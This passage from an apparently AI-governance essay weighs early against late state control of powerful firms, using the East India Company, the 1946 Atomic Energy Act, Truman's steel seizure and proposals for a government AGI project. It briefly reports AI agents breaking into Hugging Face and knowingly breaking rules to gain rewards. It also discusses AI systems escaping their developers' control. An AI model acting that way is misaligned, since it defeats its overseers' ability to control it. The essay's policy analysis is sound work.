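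The new arrangements worked badly. Three councillors sent from London outvoted Warren Hastings, the governor-general, and blocked his decisions for years. The Crown's judges and the Company's council each claimed authority over the other. When the court's sheriff tried to serve a writ on a landholder, the council sent sepoys (Indian soldiers in the Company's service) to drive the sheriff off. That is probably the closest the Company came to using its army against the British state. The authorities in London did not object, and in 1781 Parliament changed the law largely in the council's favour.

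**Pitt's India Act of 1784** followed more war, two damning parliamentary inquiries and the Company's open disobedience of the Commons, which had called for Hastings's removal in 1782. The directors agreed to remove him but gave way when the shareholders insisted on keeping him.

Charles James Fox then proposed to replace the directors with seven commissioners, named by Parliament, who could appoint and dismiss everyone in the Company's service. His opponents, William Pitt among them, called this a scheme to give Fox's party all the well-paid jobs in India. They were alarmed by the power that control of the Company would give to a faction in Britain, an early version of the fear of state domination. The bill passed the Commons easily, but George III got the Lords to reject it and dismissed the ministry.

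Pitt's own act was nearly as strong, but it left the trade and most appointments with the directors. It set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, who could read all the Company's papers, rewrite its dispatches and send their own orders if the directors delayed. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved, and the Crown could recall any Company servant from India. In a thesis on the system, Chandra calls it a "dyarchy", meaning two bodies with overlapping powers. It lasted until 1858.

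The state therefore brought the Company under its control 74 years before nationalizing it. When the Board sent four royal regiments to India in 1788 and charged the Company for them, the directors protested that the law did not allow it. Pitt passed another act declaring that the law did allow it. In return, he accepted a limit on the number of troops the Board could charge to the Company, and the Board could no longer raise salaries or award gratuities without the consent of the directors and Parliament.

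The Board did much less to stop conquest. The 1784 act declared that wars of expansion were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", yet within twenty years the Company held Delhi. By then ministers had the final say over its policy and could make it obey, but they often wanted the territory too.

**The charter acts of 1813 and 1833** arose from scheduled renewals rather than a single crisis. The Company's privileges ran for twenty years at a time, and each renewal gave merchants shut out by the monopoly a chance to attack it. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to them but left the Company its tea and China trade. It also enlarged the Board's powers and made the Company's senior appointments subject to the Crown's approval, according to *The Government of India*, Courtenay Ilbert's digest of the statutes. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining trade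 but let it continue to govern India in trust for the Crown.

The *Charter Act 1853* let the East India Company rule only until Parliament provided otherwise, and had the Crown nominate some of its directors. The rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's own Indian soldiers, ended its rule, and the *Government of India Act* of 1858 transferred its territories and powers to the Crown. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* says the transfer was not difficult because the Company was already much weaker than it had once been.

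### Why it did not fight

The simplest reason is that the Company's army could not reach Britain. Its soldiers were mostly Indians, paid from Indian taxes and loans from Indian bankers, and nobody could have shipped them past the Royal Navy to coerce Parliament. By the definition used here, the Company never had decisive capability, even when it had twice as many soldiers as the British state.

As the East India Company grew, it also needed more money. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, compare it with the Dutch East and West India Companies and the Hudson's Bay Company. Such firms could run ports and shipping at a profit, but governing and defending large territories cost more than it brought in. Meanwhile, European states were getting better at raising money and ruling at a distance. All four companies went bankrupt or lost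 their governing powers to the state.

Contrary to premise 2 of the timing argument, the state's power to enforce its rules on these four firms grew over time. This is good evidence against any general rule that a state must act early or not at all. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of the four firms could turn its strength overseas into strength at home.

The directors came to think of their power as their own. Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings and found that the directors at first defended their position as a privilege granted by the state, but spoke of it as a right after the conquest of Bengal. But they pressed this claim in petitions to Parliament, where they had many friends.

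### Friends in Parliament

A firm can also escape control by capturing the legislature, so that the lawmakers who should supervise it serve its interests. Men who returned rich from India bought seats in the Commons, and some of the Company's own directors held seats too. John Purling, who had commanded Company ships and served as a director, sat there for most of the years between 1770 and 1790, when Parliament wrote the first two acts.

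According to Srivastava, these connections softened the settlement of 1773. The Commons also cleared Clive after investigating his fortune. Edmund Burke, who led the impeachment of Hastings for his conduct in India, expected to lose because of the Company's influence. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, after a seven-year trial.

Even without bribes, the state had reasons to leave the Company alone. Ministers counted on the Company's annual payment to the Treasury, and North protected its monopoly because that was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain. IGNOU's course text *Constitutional Developments 1757-1858* describes the 1773 act as a compromise that served Britain's influential elite.

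But the Company's friends could not save it when it ran out of money, and both 1773 acts passed by enormous majorities. Its influence won it delay and better terms, and kept individuals out of prison.

An AI developer could take this route without a technical lead and long before it had decisive capability. It would need only money, former employees in office and a government that depended on its taxes or services. A state worried about losing control might therefore do better to regulate lobbying and officials' shareholdings than to take over the firm, at least while AI progress is slow enough for politics to matter.

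### Who paid for the delay

Most of those who paid were in Bengal. A House of Commons committee counted £5.9 million in gifts from the princes and other inhabitants of Bengal between 1757 and 1766, excluding Clive's grant after Plassey. *The East India Company* (Dalrymple, 2015) describes the Company's rule as a century of conquest and plunder.

The rains failed in 1769, and the famine that followed killed perhaps a third of Bengal's people by the traditional estimate, though some later historians put the toll much lower. Many historians blame the Company for making the famine deadlier, because it kept demanding taxes from starving districts. Hastings reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died and that the Company had nevertheless collected more in 1771 than in 1768. Phillips and Sharman count the famine among the scandals that led to the Company's "creeping nationalization".

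The earlier inequality left out harm of this kind. It counted the loss if a firm escapes control for good, but a firm can do terrible damage before the state gets round to controlling it. Let D be the damage that a firm needing control does during the wait. Acting now is then better when

C(1 − p) < p[(s0 − s1)L + s0D].

Suppose p = 0.1 and s0 = 0.95 as before, but enforcement power does not fall, so s1 is also 0.95. If D is 50, acting now is worthwhile as long as C is below about 5.3. That is close to the limit of 5 in the earlier example, where enforcement power fell by half and waiting did no damage. Acting early can therefore be worthwhile even if late control is certain to work.

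The case for early control assumes that it would have prevented the damage, which is doubtful in Bengal. Parliament could have taken control in 1767, two years before the rains failed, but it claimed a share of the taxes instead. India had further great famines under direct Crown rule, in the 1870s and 1890s. The people of Bengal had no vote in the Company or in Parliament, so moving power from one to the other gave them little protection.

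State control from the start caused a different problem. The French king founded an East India company in 1664 and had royal officials run it. French kings promised investors in several such companies a secure monopoly, control of the management and safety for their capital, and broke every promise. The shares became so unattractive that nobles could pay off fines by buying them. Phillips and Sharman blame such royal interference for the failure of the French, Danish and Portuguese companies. If an English king had done the same, the Company might never have ruled Bengal, but the Dutch might have taken the trade. Early control of AI firms raises a similar worry about foreign competitors.

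### How far the comparison carries

The Company's distance from Britain made it hard to supervise but also safe to leave alone. Srivastava quotes a parliamentary complaint from the early 1800s that such a body would endanger "the stability of the state" if its wealth were not so far away. An American AI developer keeps its staff and much of its hardware within reach of the police, but if it became dangerous, distance would not protect the government.

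Parliament also had more time to correct its mistakes than governments may have with AI. It passed the Regulating Act sixteen years after Plassey, watched the weak law fail, and repaired it with Pitt's act eleven years later. This is how Collingridge thought people should handle a technology they do not understand. An AI takeoff lasting several years might leave time for one such correction, but if it lasted only a few months, the first attempt would have to work.

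The Company's privileges also expired periodically, so ministers could change the terms without proving an emergency, and the Company had to persuade Parliament to renew them. AI developers hold no charter that expires. A licence to train the largest models would give a government the same advantage, at far less cost than ownership, if it expired every year or two, but a twenty-year term would be too long to be useful.

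The Company's history may most closely parallel the danger Christiano describes, in which a developer loses control of its own AI. The directors in London often could not control their men in India. Hastings kept fighting wars that nobody at home had authorised, and when the directors told him to stay out of quarrels between Indian powers, he replied that the Mughal emperor's rule was too fragile to count as a power. Government orders to the directors achieved little if officials in Calcutta ignored them. The 1784 act therefore let the Crown recall officials directly, a threat that worked on men who hoped to retire to England with their money. Hastings resigned and sailed home in 1785, and the Commons impeached him two years later. A government would have no comparable threat to use against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

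## Atomic energy in 1946 and the steel mills in 1952: what the United States could take over

Parliament took 85 years to absorb the East India Company. The United States put the whole field of atomic energy under state ownership with a single law in August 1946, a year after it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. In April 1952 President Truman tried to take over most of the American steel industry by executive order, and the Supreme Court made him return the mills within two months. Both cases bear on how an American government could take over an AI firm and whether it would gain by moving early.

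### The atomic monopoly

The US Army had built the first atomic bombs in the secret wartime Manhattan Project. In October 1945 Congress received a bill, drafted by War Department lawyers, on who should run atomic energy in peacetime. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, they objected mainly to the power it gave the military and to its strict secrecy rules. Congress turned instead to a bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946.

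The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can power a bomb) and of every plant that could make it in quantity. Companies could run those plants under contract, with frequent inspections. Laboratories could keep equipment that could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

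An AI law could copy that threshold by exempting small computing clusters, but its limit would go out of date much faster. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes far less.

The secrecy rules went further than anything Congress had passed before. Nearly all information about making atomic weapons, fissionable material or atomic power became "restricted data" from the moment somebody thought of it, a rule officials came to call "born classified". It covered private citizens too, so a physicist working alone could produce a secret he was not cleared to possess. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science unrestricted, but Congress could not find a workable line between basic science and technique, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made it favor stricter controls.

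Congress took more care over who would control the bomb's production. A military committee could challenge the commission's decisions, and the president had the final say. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and it had to keep a joint committee of eighteen legislators fully informed. These checks did not extend to using the weapons, which the act does not address. People still often cite the act as the only statutory basis for the president's authority to launch them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

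### What early control achieved and cost

The monopoly kept the bomb out of private hands, though no private company had been close to building one. It also got companies used to obeying the government. In the 1960s four companies held permits for private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. They stopped this research when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to.

Secrecy was harder to enforce against publishers. In 1950 the commission got *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, which planned to print a similar article, but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. AI research would be even harder to keep secret, because far more people work on it in far more countries.

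The 1946 act cut Britain and Canada off from American atomic research, although their scientists had helped to build the bomb under wartime agreements to share the results. Britain decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Its leaders also wanted a bomb for national standing, so they might have built it anyway, but the act removed their best reason to rely on an ally. McMahon reportedly said later that he had not known of the wartime promises. Congress allowed some sharing of data on reactors and fissionable material in October 1951, but full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958.

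The United States had also tried to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would surrender its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Each government wanted the other to disarm or submit to inspection first, which is close to Fearon's commitment problem. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

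Historians disagree about how far American policy caused this race. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin would have wanted one whatever the United States had offered. Martin Sherwin and other critics put more weight on distrust. Roosevelt and Churchill had hidden the project from the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, and some of Truman's advisers hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. On the 1946 act, the dates favour Holloway, because Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, a year before the act, and his spies had already supplied much of the design. It is therefore hard to see how the legal monopoly could have started the race, though it failed to prevent it.

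Secrecy more plausibly played a part, and it began before any state control. From 1940, American physicists voluntarily withheld papers on nuclear fission at the urging of the refugee scientist Leo Szilard. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, used heavy water instead and were short of it throughout the war. But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing papers on the atomic nucleus and inferred that the subject had become secret. A leading AI lab that abruptly stopped publishing might likewise slow its rivals and alarm them.

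Congress relaxed the monopoly in stages. A 1954 act let private companies own reactors under licence and opened more information to industry and friendly countries. It kept government ownership of fissionable material, so a power company could own its reactor but not its fuel. In August 1964 Congress dropped the finding that the government must hold title to that material, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The secrecy rule lasted longer, and in 2001 the energy secretary applied it to a privately developed method of separating isotopes with lasers.

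The early takeover of atomic energy was reversible, which counts against the fear that state ownership of AI could never end. The drafters of the 1946 act expected to revise it, and the act states that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy. That clause is consistent with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions about new technology open to correction, although eighteen years was a long time to wait for the correction.

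### An industry the state had built itself

Most of what the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1946 came from the Army. The Atomic Energy Act required the president to transfer the Manhattan Project's plants, materials, weapons and patents to the commission. The private property affected was mostly a few patents and small stocks of material.

Firms such as DuPont had supplied engineering skill that the Army lacked. But the government had paid for the plants, owned them and controlled the uranium, and no contractor could have sold a bomb to another customer. The government had no independent firm to overcome, so the case gives little evidence about premise 2 of the timing argument, that enforcement power falls as a firm grows stronger.

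The main objection to treating the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, as some recent proposals do, is that private companies developed frontier AI with private money and sold it to customers. *Soft Nationalization* made much the same point in its 2024 forecast.

The government would also have to keep the staff after a takeover. The newsletter writer jhallard lists tacit knowledge, the skill people carry in their heads, among the practical difficulties in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The government could seize a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the machines it runs on, but the researchers who know how to improve it could resign. During the Second World War, patriotism and fear of a German bomb brought many of the best physicists to the Army. AI researchers might respond similarly to a war, but probably not to a dispute over who should own their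 employer.

### Truman takes the steel mills

In 1952 the steel companies were private and rich, and they had plenty of lawyers. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union wanted a new contract. The union put off a strike for 99 days while a federal wage board looked for a settlement. The union accepted the board's proposal, but the companies refused. A few hours before the strike was due to begin on 9 April, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's mills.

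Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) on 2 June.

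The Court ruled against Truman six to three, as EBSCO's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* records. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures to stop strikes and rejected the idea. Truman reported to Congress twice in April 1952, but Congress did nothing. After the ruling he returned the mills, and the union struck for more than seven weeks. The strike cut steel production sharply, but the American army in Korea kept fighting.

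Steel was indispensable to the war, but this gave the companies no means of resisting the government. They complied within hours, though they thought the order illegal. Truman could easily enforce the order but lacked the legal authority to give it. The timing argument is about the opposite problem, where a state has the authority to give an order but may lose the power to enforce it. Today, government action against a frontier developer would be much more likely to fail because it lacked legal authority than because it couldn't be enforced.

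### Seizing an AI firm, with and without Congress

Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, express or implied. His authority is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a very hard case to make.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
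3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

If Congress passed a law to take over an AI developer, the seizure would fall into Jackson's first category. Jackson supposed nobody would doubt that Congress could run all war supply as a government business. The firm could still argue about compensation, and perhaps about free speech, but it would have little hope of staying independent.

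Without such a law, the government would argue that the case falls in the twilight zone because Congress has been silent about seizing AI firms. The firm would argue for the third category. Jackson put the steel seizure there because Truman had ignored statutes in which Congress had already set other procedures for taking property. Some of those statutes have since lapsed, but an AI firm could point to others. One is a 1945 law, discussed in Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, which bars a federal agency from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a statute specifically authorizes it. The government might look for authority in the Defense Production Act, but courts are wary of finding vast powers in vague wording, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

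A graver emergency might change the result, because five of the nine justices either accepted emergency action by the president or declined to rule it out. The three dissenters would have upheld even the steel seizure. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed other procedures. Without such procedures, he thought, the president's power depended on how serious the crisis was. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or attack.

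A developer about to escape state control would be a far worse emergency than a strike, but the president would have to convince a court that the escape was near. If premise 3 is right, officials will not be able to see that moment coming, which makes early action attractive but would also weaken the legal case for it.

It is also uncertain how firmly today's Supreme Court would apply the precedent. According to the American Constitution Society (2025), two justices relied on it in 2025 in dissents against what they saw as too much deference to the Trump administration. The administration has also used the case. *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) traces the administration's defence of the Venezuela invasion to a suggestion in one of the opinions that long practice by past presidents can help to define their powers.

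Even an illegal seizure might achieve its purpose. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, more than half the length of a three-month AI takeoff. He could then hand the mills back, but a government that held an AI developer for that long could copy its models, and a court could not be sure of recovering every copy.

### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Justice William Douglas, who voted with the majority in the steel case, wrote that this applies even to a seizure lasting a week. He concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

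American courts usually measure compensation by market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, up from $18.5 billion two years earlier. The 1946 act let the commission set a price, and an owner who rejected it could collect half at once and sue for more. Under that rule, Anthropic shareholders who rejected an offer of $380 billion could receive $190 billion while the case went on.

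Only the part of this payment that does harm should count toward C, the harm done by control in the earlier formula. The payment itself moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, so the harm is any damage done by the extra taxes or borrowing. Acting early has a financial advantage, since Anthropic would have cost about a twentieth as much in 2024, but a government buying then could easily have picked the wrong firm.

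The valuation would be open to dispute. Grogan argues that such prices are inflated, because cloud companies invest in AI developers that hand the money back as payment for computing. A court that agreed might award less. In the steel case, the Supreme Court thought the losses from seizing a going business might be impossible to measure, and an unreleased model is much harder to value than a steel mill.

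Senator Bernie Sanders argues for taking a share on different grounds. He says AI companies built their models from the work of writers, artists and scientists without paying them, so the public should reclaim the wealth. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, objected that the Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes. A company that owes authors money still owns its property, so such claims might reduce the firm's value but probably would not remove the government's duty to pay.

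Lighter controls should cost the government much less. Elon Musk's xAI claimed that a California law requiring disclosures about training data took its trade secrets without compensation. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secret, and that xAI appealed. The law is less settled on whether the government must compensate companies for bans and forced sales. Companies have usually fought national-security restrictions on software as violations of free speech or due process, so *TakeTok*, an article on the proposed TikTok ban, found little case law on compensation.

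### Legislating early, seizing late

The two cases are fairly good evidence for legislating early but almost none for seizing strong firms early, since in neither case did a state do that and benefit. The atomic law succeeded partly because almost no industry existed to object. If Congress had waited ten years, it would have faced power companies that wanted their own reactors. The steel seizure came in the middle of a crisis, but it failed because Congress had not authorized it, and an order given a year earlier would have had the same defect.

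Congress took control of atomic energy in 1946, before a private industry had formed. It is too late to do the same with AI, because the developers already have customers, investors and lobbyists, and they will gain more of them each year that Congress waits.

Jackson described how Congress could pass a law authorizing seizure before any seizure takes place. It can grant emergency powers that take effect only when a president invokes them, and in 1939 the attorney general counted 99 statutes of this kind. Jackson warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers." A similar law for AI could state what officials must prove before taking control of a developer, who outside the presidency must agree, when control ends and how the owners get paid. In the earlier formula, such a law would raise s1, the chance that later control succeeds, without incurring most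 of C now.

He also suspected that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies. Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend basic rights when public order was in danger. Governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain gave its ministers sweeping powers in both world wars and remained free, which Jackson attributed to Parliament's ability to dismiss the ministers. A dormant AI law that let the US president alone declare the emergency would be closer to the German arrangement.

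The law would give officials authority, but they would also need the expertise to use it. Sawyer could leave the steel managers in place because anyone could see whether steel was leaving the mills. Officials who left an AI developer's managers in charge would need their own experts to tell whether a training run had stopped, and they would have to hire and train those experts before the emergency.

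## Proposals for a government AGI project, and the charge that it would start a race

Private companies built frontier AI, so a government that wants the position it had in atomic energy in 1946 has to overtake them or absorb them. Several writers have described how Washington might do this through a government project, which goes further than subordinating the firms because the state would also run the research. Critics object that such a project would push other states to race.

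### Aschenbrenner's Project

The best-known proposal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast and says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option.

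Much of his case is about theft. He thinks China could steal both the models and the research secrets of any private American lab, so a lead held by such a lab would be worthless. Keeping out a determined state would require strict vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, sealed government offices and guards at the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes an equally alarming claim, that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) supports the worry more soberly, using a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND. No AI company had then reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only the top two levels offer protection against states.

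This is a good argument for government help with security, but intelligence agencies could guard several private labs without merging them. The precautions would also slow the work and make recruitment harder, whoever owns the lab. Belfield describes windowless rooms, bans on personal phones, intrusive questions about money and sex, and the exclusion of many foreign researchers.

Aschenbrenner also thinks no private company is fit to hold so much power. Superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he compares leaving it with a chief executive to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. An executive whose staff had mostly been replaced by AI could attempt a coup without their help. American courts and military traditions have restrained the government for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they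 were tested". (Whether those courts and traditions could restrain a government armed with superintelligence is a separate dispute.)

He expects competition to make private labs hurry through the most dangerous period. A government with a clear lead over China could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. He thinks ordinary regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but not if officials had to make such decisions every week on ambiguous evidence. Once ahead, the United States would share development with its allies and offer other countries the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves.

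Aschenbrenner imagines the project as a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies, or as contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, so it need not involve nationalization. The labs would merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

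He writes that the important question is "not if but when", and that starting earlier seems better because the government would need a couple of years to secure the labs, brief officials and get a merged organisation working. He still expects the project to start late. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the full American effort to build them began only in December 1941.

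Aschenbrenner is sure that the government would step in if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, which assumes the government would still have the power to do so. But he also thinks the head of a private lab might be able to overthrow the government. If so, a government that acted late could fail to take control, and the project would not be inevitable.

### His dates against events

The timetable starts from Aschenbrenner's view, in his overview of the essays, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". His technical forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model already did better than such experts on advanced science questions.

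Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations of that break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get rewards. Aschenbrenner put the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence in 2030. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is compatible with those dates, but he had in mind a decade of progress in a year, which is much faster than a doubling.

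Aschenbrenner's political forecasts look weaker. He expected a somber mood in Washington and open discussion of an AGI Manhattan Project by 2026 or 2027. But the June 2026 order rejected even licensing, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has used the fear of losing ground to competitors as an argument against regulation. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race to superintelligence. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still selling rival models. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so he could still be right, but the merger he describes would have to happen quickly.

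Some people in the industry are sympathetic to the idea. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI might be better as a government project, but his company continued to develop and sell its own models.

### How the later designs would work

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The commission made speed the goal, whereas Aschenbrenner at least wanted a lead that would give the government time to work on safety.

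Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised government AGI project could avoid disaster, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Her design relies on the technical teams closest to the models to raise the alarm. They would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. In the companies' own safety rules, that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. A tenfold increase would require three checks under OpenAI's rule but only one under either of the others.

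One proposal for a government AGI project would model its emergency reporting on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both technical staff and leaders could order a pause, and the project would have to make a positive case that each new stage was safe before starting it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block training runs. The board would also limit how much research AI could do without people, and auditors and a risk-monitoring team would check the managers. A separate division would prepare for crises with rival states, and another group would develop ways to verify a treaty.

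These are sensible precautions, but they would fit badly with the commission's purpose. A board that can stop the project is useful only if the president accepts its decision even when intelligence reports place China a few months behind. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this problem and wants the leadership to stay willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly. Congress would have to write that into the project's mandate, because a law ordering officials to win a race gives them a reason to overrule the board.

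She also describes how a government could end private frontier training by controlling chips, without seizing any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can make companies accept national defense contracts and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The government could use the act to claim the newest chips and the largest data centres for its own project. Private developers would keep their staff, offices and existing models but would lack the hardware to train a frontier successor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the act permits this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

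The method would work quickly only if it covered data centres that already exist. If the project instead bought every new AI chip in the world, it would own about 70% of the world's stock after twelve months, assuming the growth rate used in the earlier embargo example, and private firms would have had a year to train on the rest.

Buying every new chip would also require help from abroad. American firms design the chips, but the Dutch company ASML makes essential manufacturing equipment and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of the chips. This dependence is one reason Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and receive tiered access based partly on what they pay.

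Belfield's partnership would grow in stages. The members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model under strict testing. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Later they would bring in the remaining private and national developers. Chip makers would sell the most advanced chips mainly to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it. In the final stage, rival states could monitor an arms-control agreement through the partnership. Washington would probably make the final decisions throughout, but allies could object or leave.

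Belfield compares this allied partnership with a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. The purely American project comes first on security but last on avoiding hostile competition, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. These rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate without a consensus. The F-35 is also known for delays and cost overruns. Belfield says the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, so they would come too late for a takeoff lasting months.

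Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction. They think Washington may well choose such a project and that it would be a mistake. It would have to keep its lead over China, keep dangerous models from terrorists, avoid war, find enough chips and new methods, align its AI with human intentions, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. A single failure would defeat the project. If it had a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, and the hurdles were independent, it would clear all seven about 48% of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration, and in reality success at one hurdle would affect the odds at the next.)

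Barnett and Scher rate the risks of the four futures as follows.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from private development to a national project reduces misuse but makes war and a lasting harmful regime more likely. It leaves the risk of losing control as high as before, so it has little appeal for anyone who mainly fears that risk. The ratings are, however, the judgments of two people who favour a halt, not measurements.

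### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. An advocate of racing has to believe both claims, but Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who does should be afraid to race.

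The first danger they raise is war. With a decisive advantage, American AI could overcome Chinese and Russian nuclear deterrents, so both governments would regard an American project as a threat to their existence. Like Fearon's declining state, they would have to act before the project succeeded, perhaps through a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres.

Better secrecy does not solve the problem. If China can steal the project's work, the United States gains no lead, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the project to escape this danger. Rival states might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay hidden, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might choose not to attack because it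 expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety.

They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games can show what informed players consider plausible, but they are weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

The second danger is loss of control. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities jump so fast that other states cannot catch up. During such a jump, safety methods tested on weaker systems are most likely to fail, and researchers have the least time to find new ones. A system able to defeat every army would also do the most harm if it escaped. Even if the project kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race could destroy the democracy the project was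 supposed to defend, because it would give those few people this advantage quickly and in secret.

Advocates might reply that a race is bad but unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, where each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two figures the wrong way round, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.)

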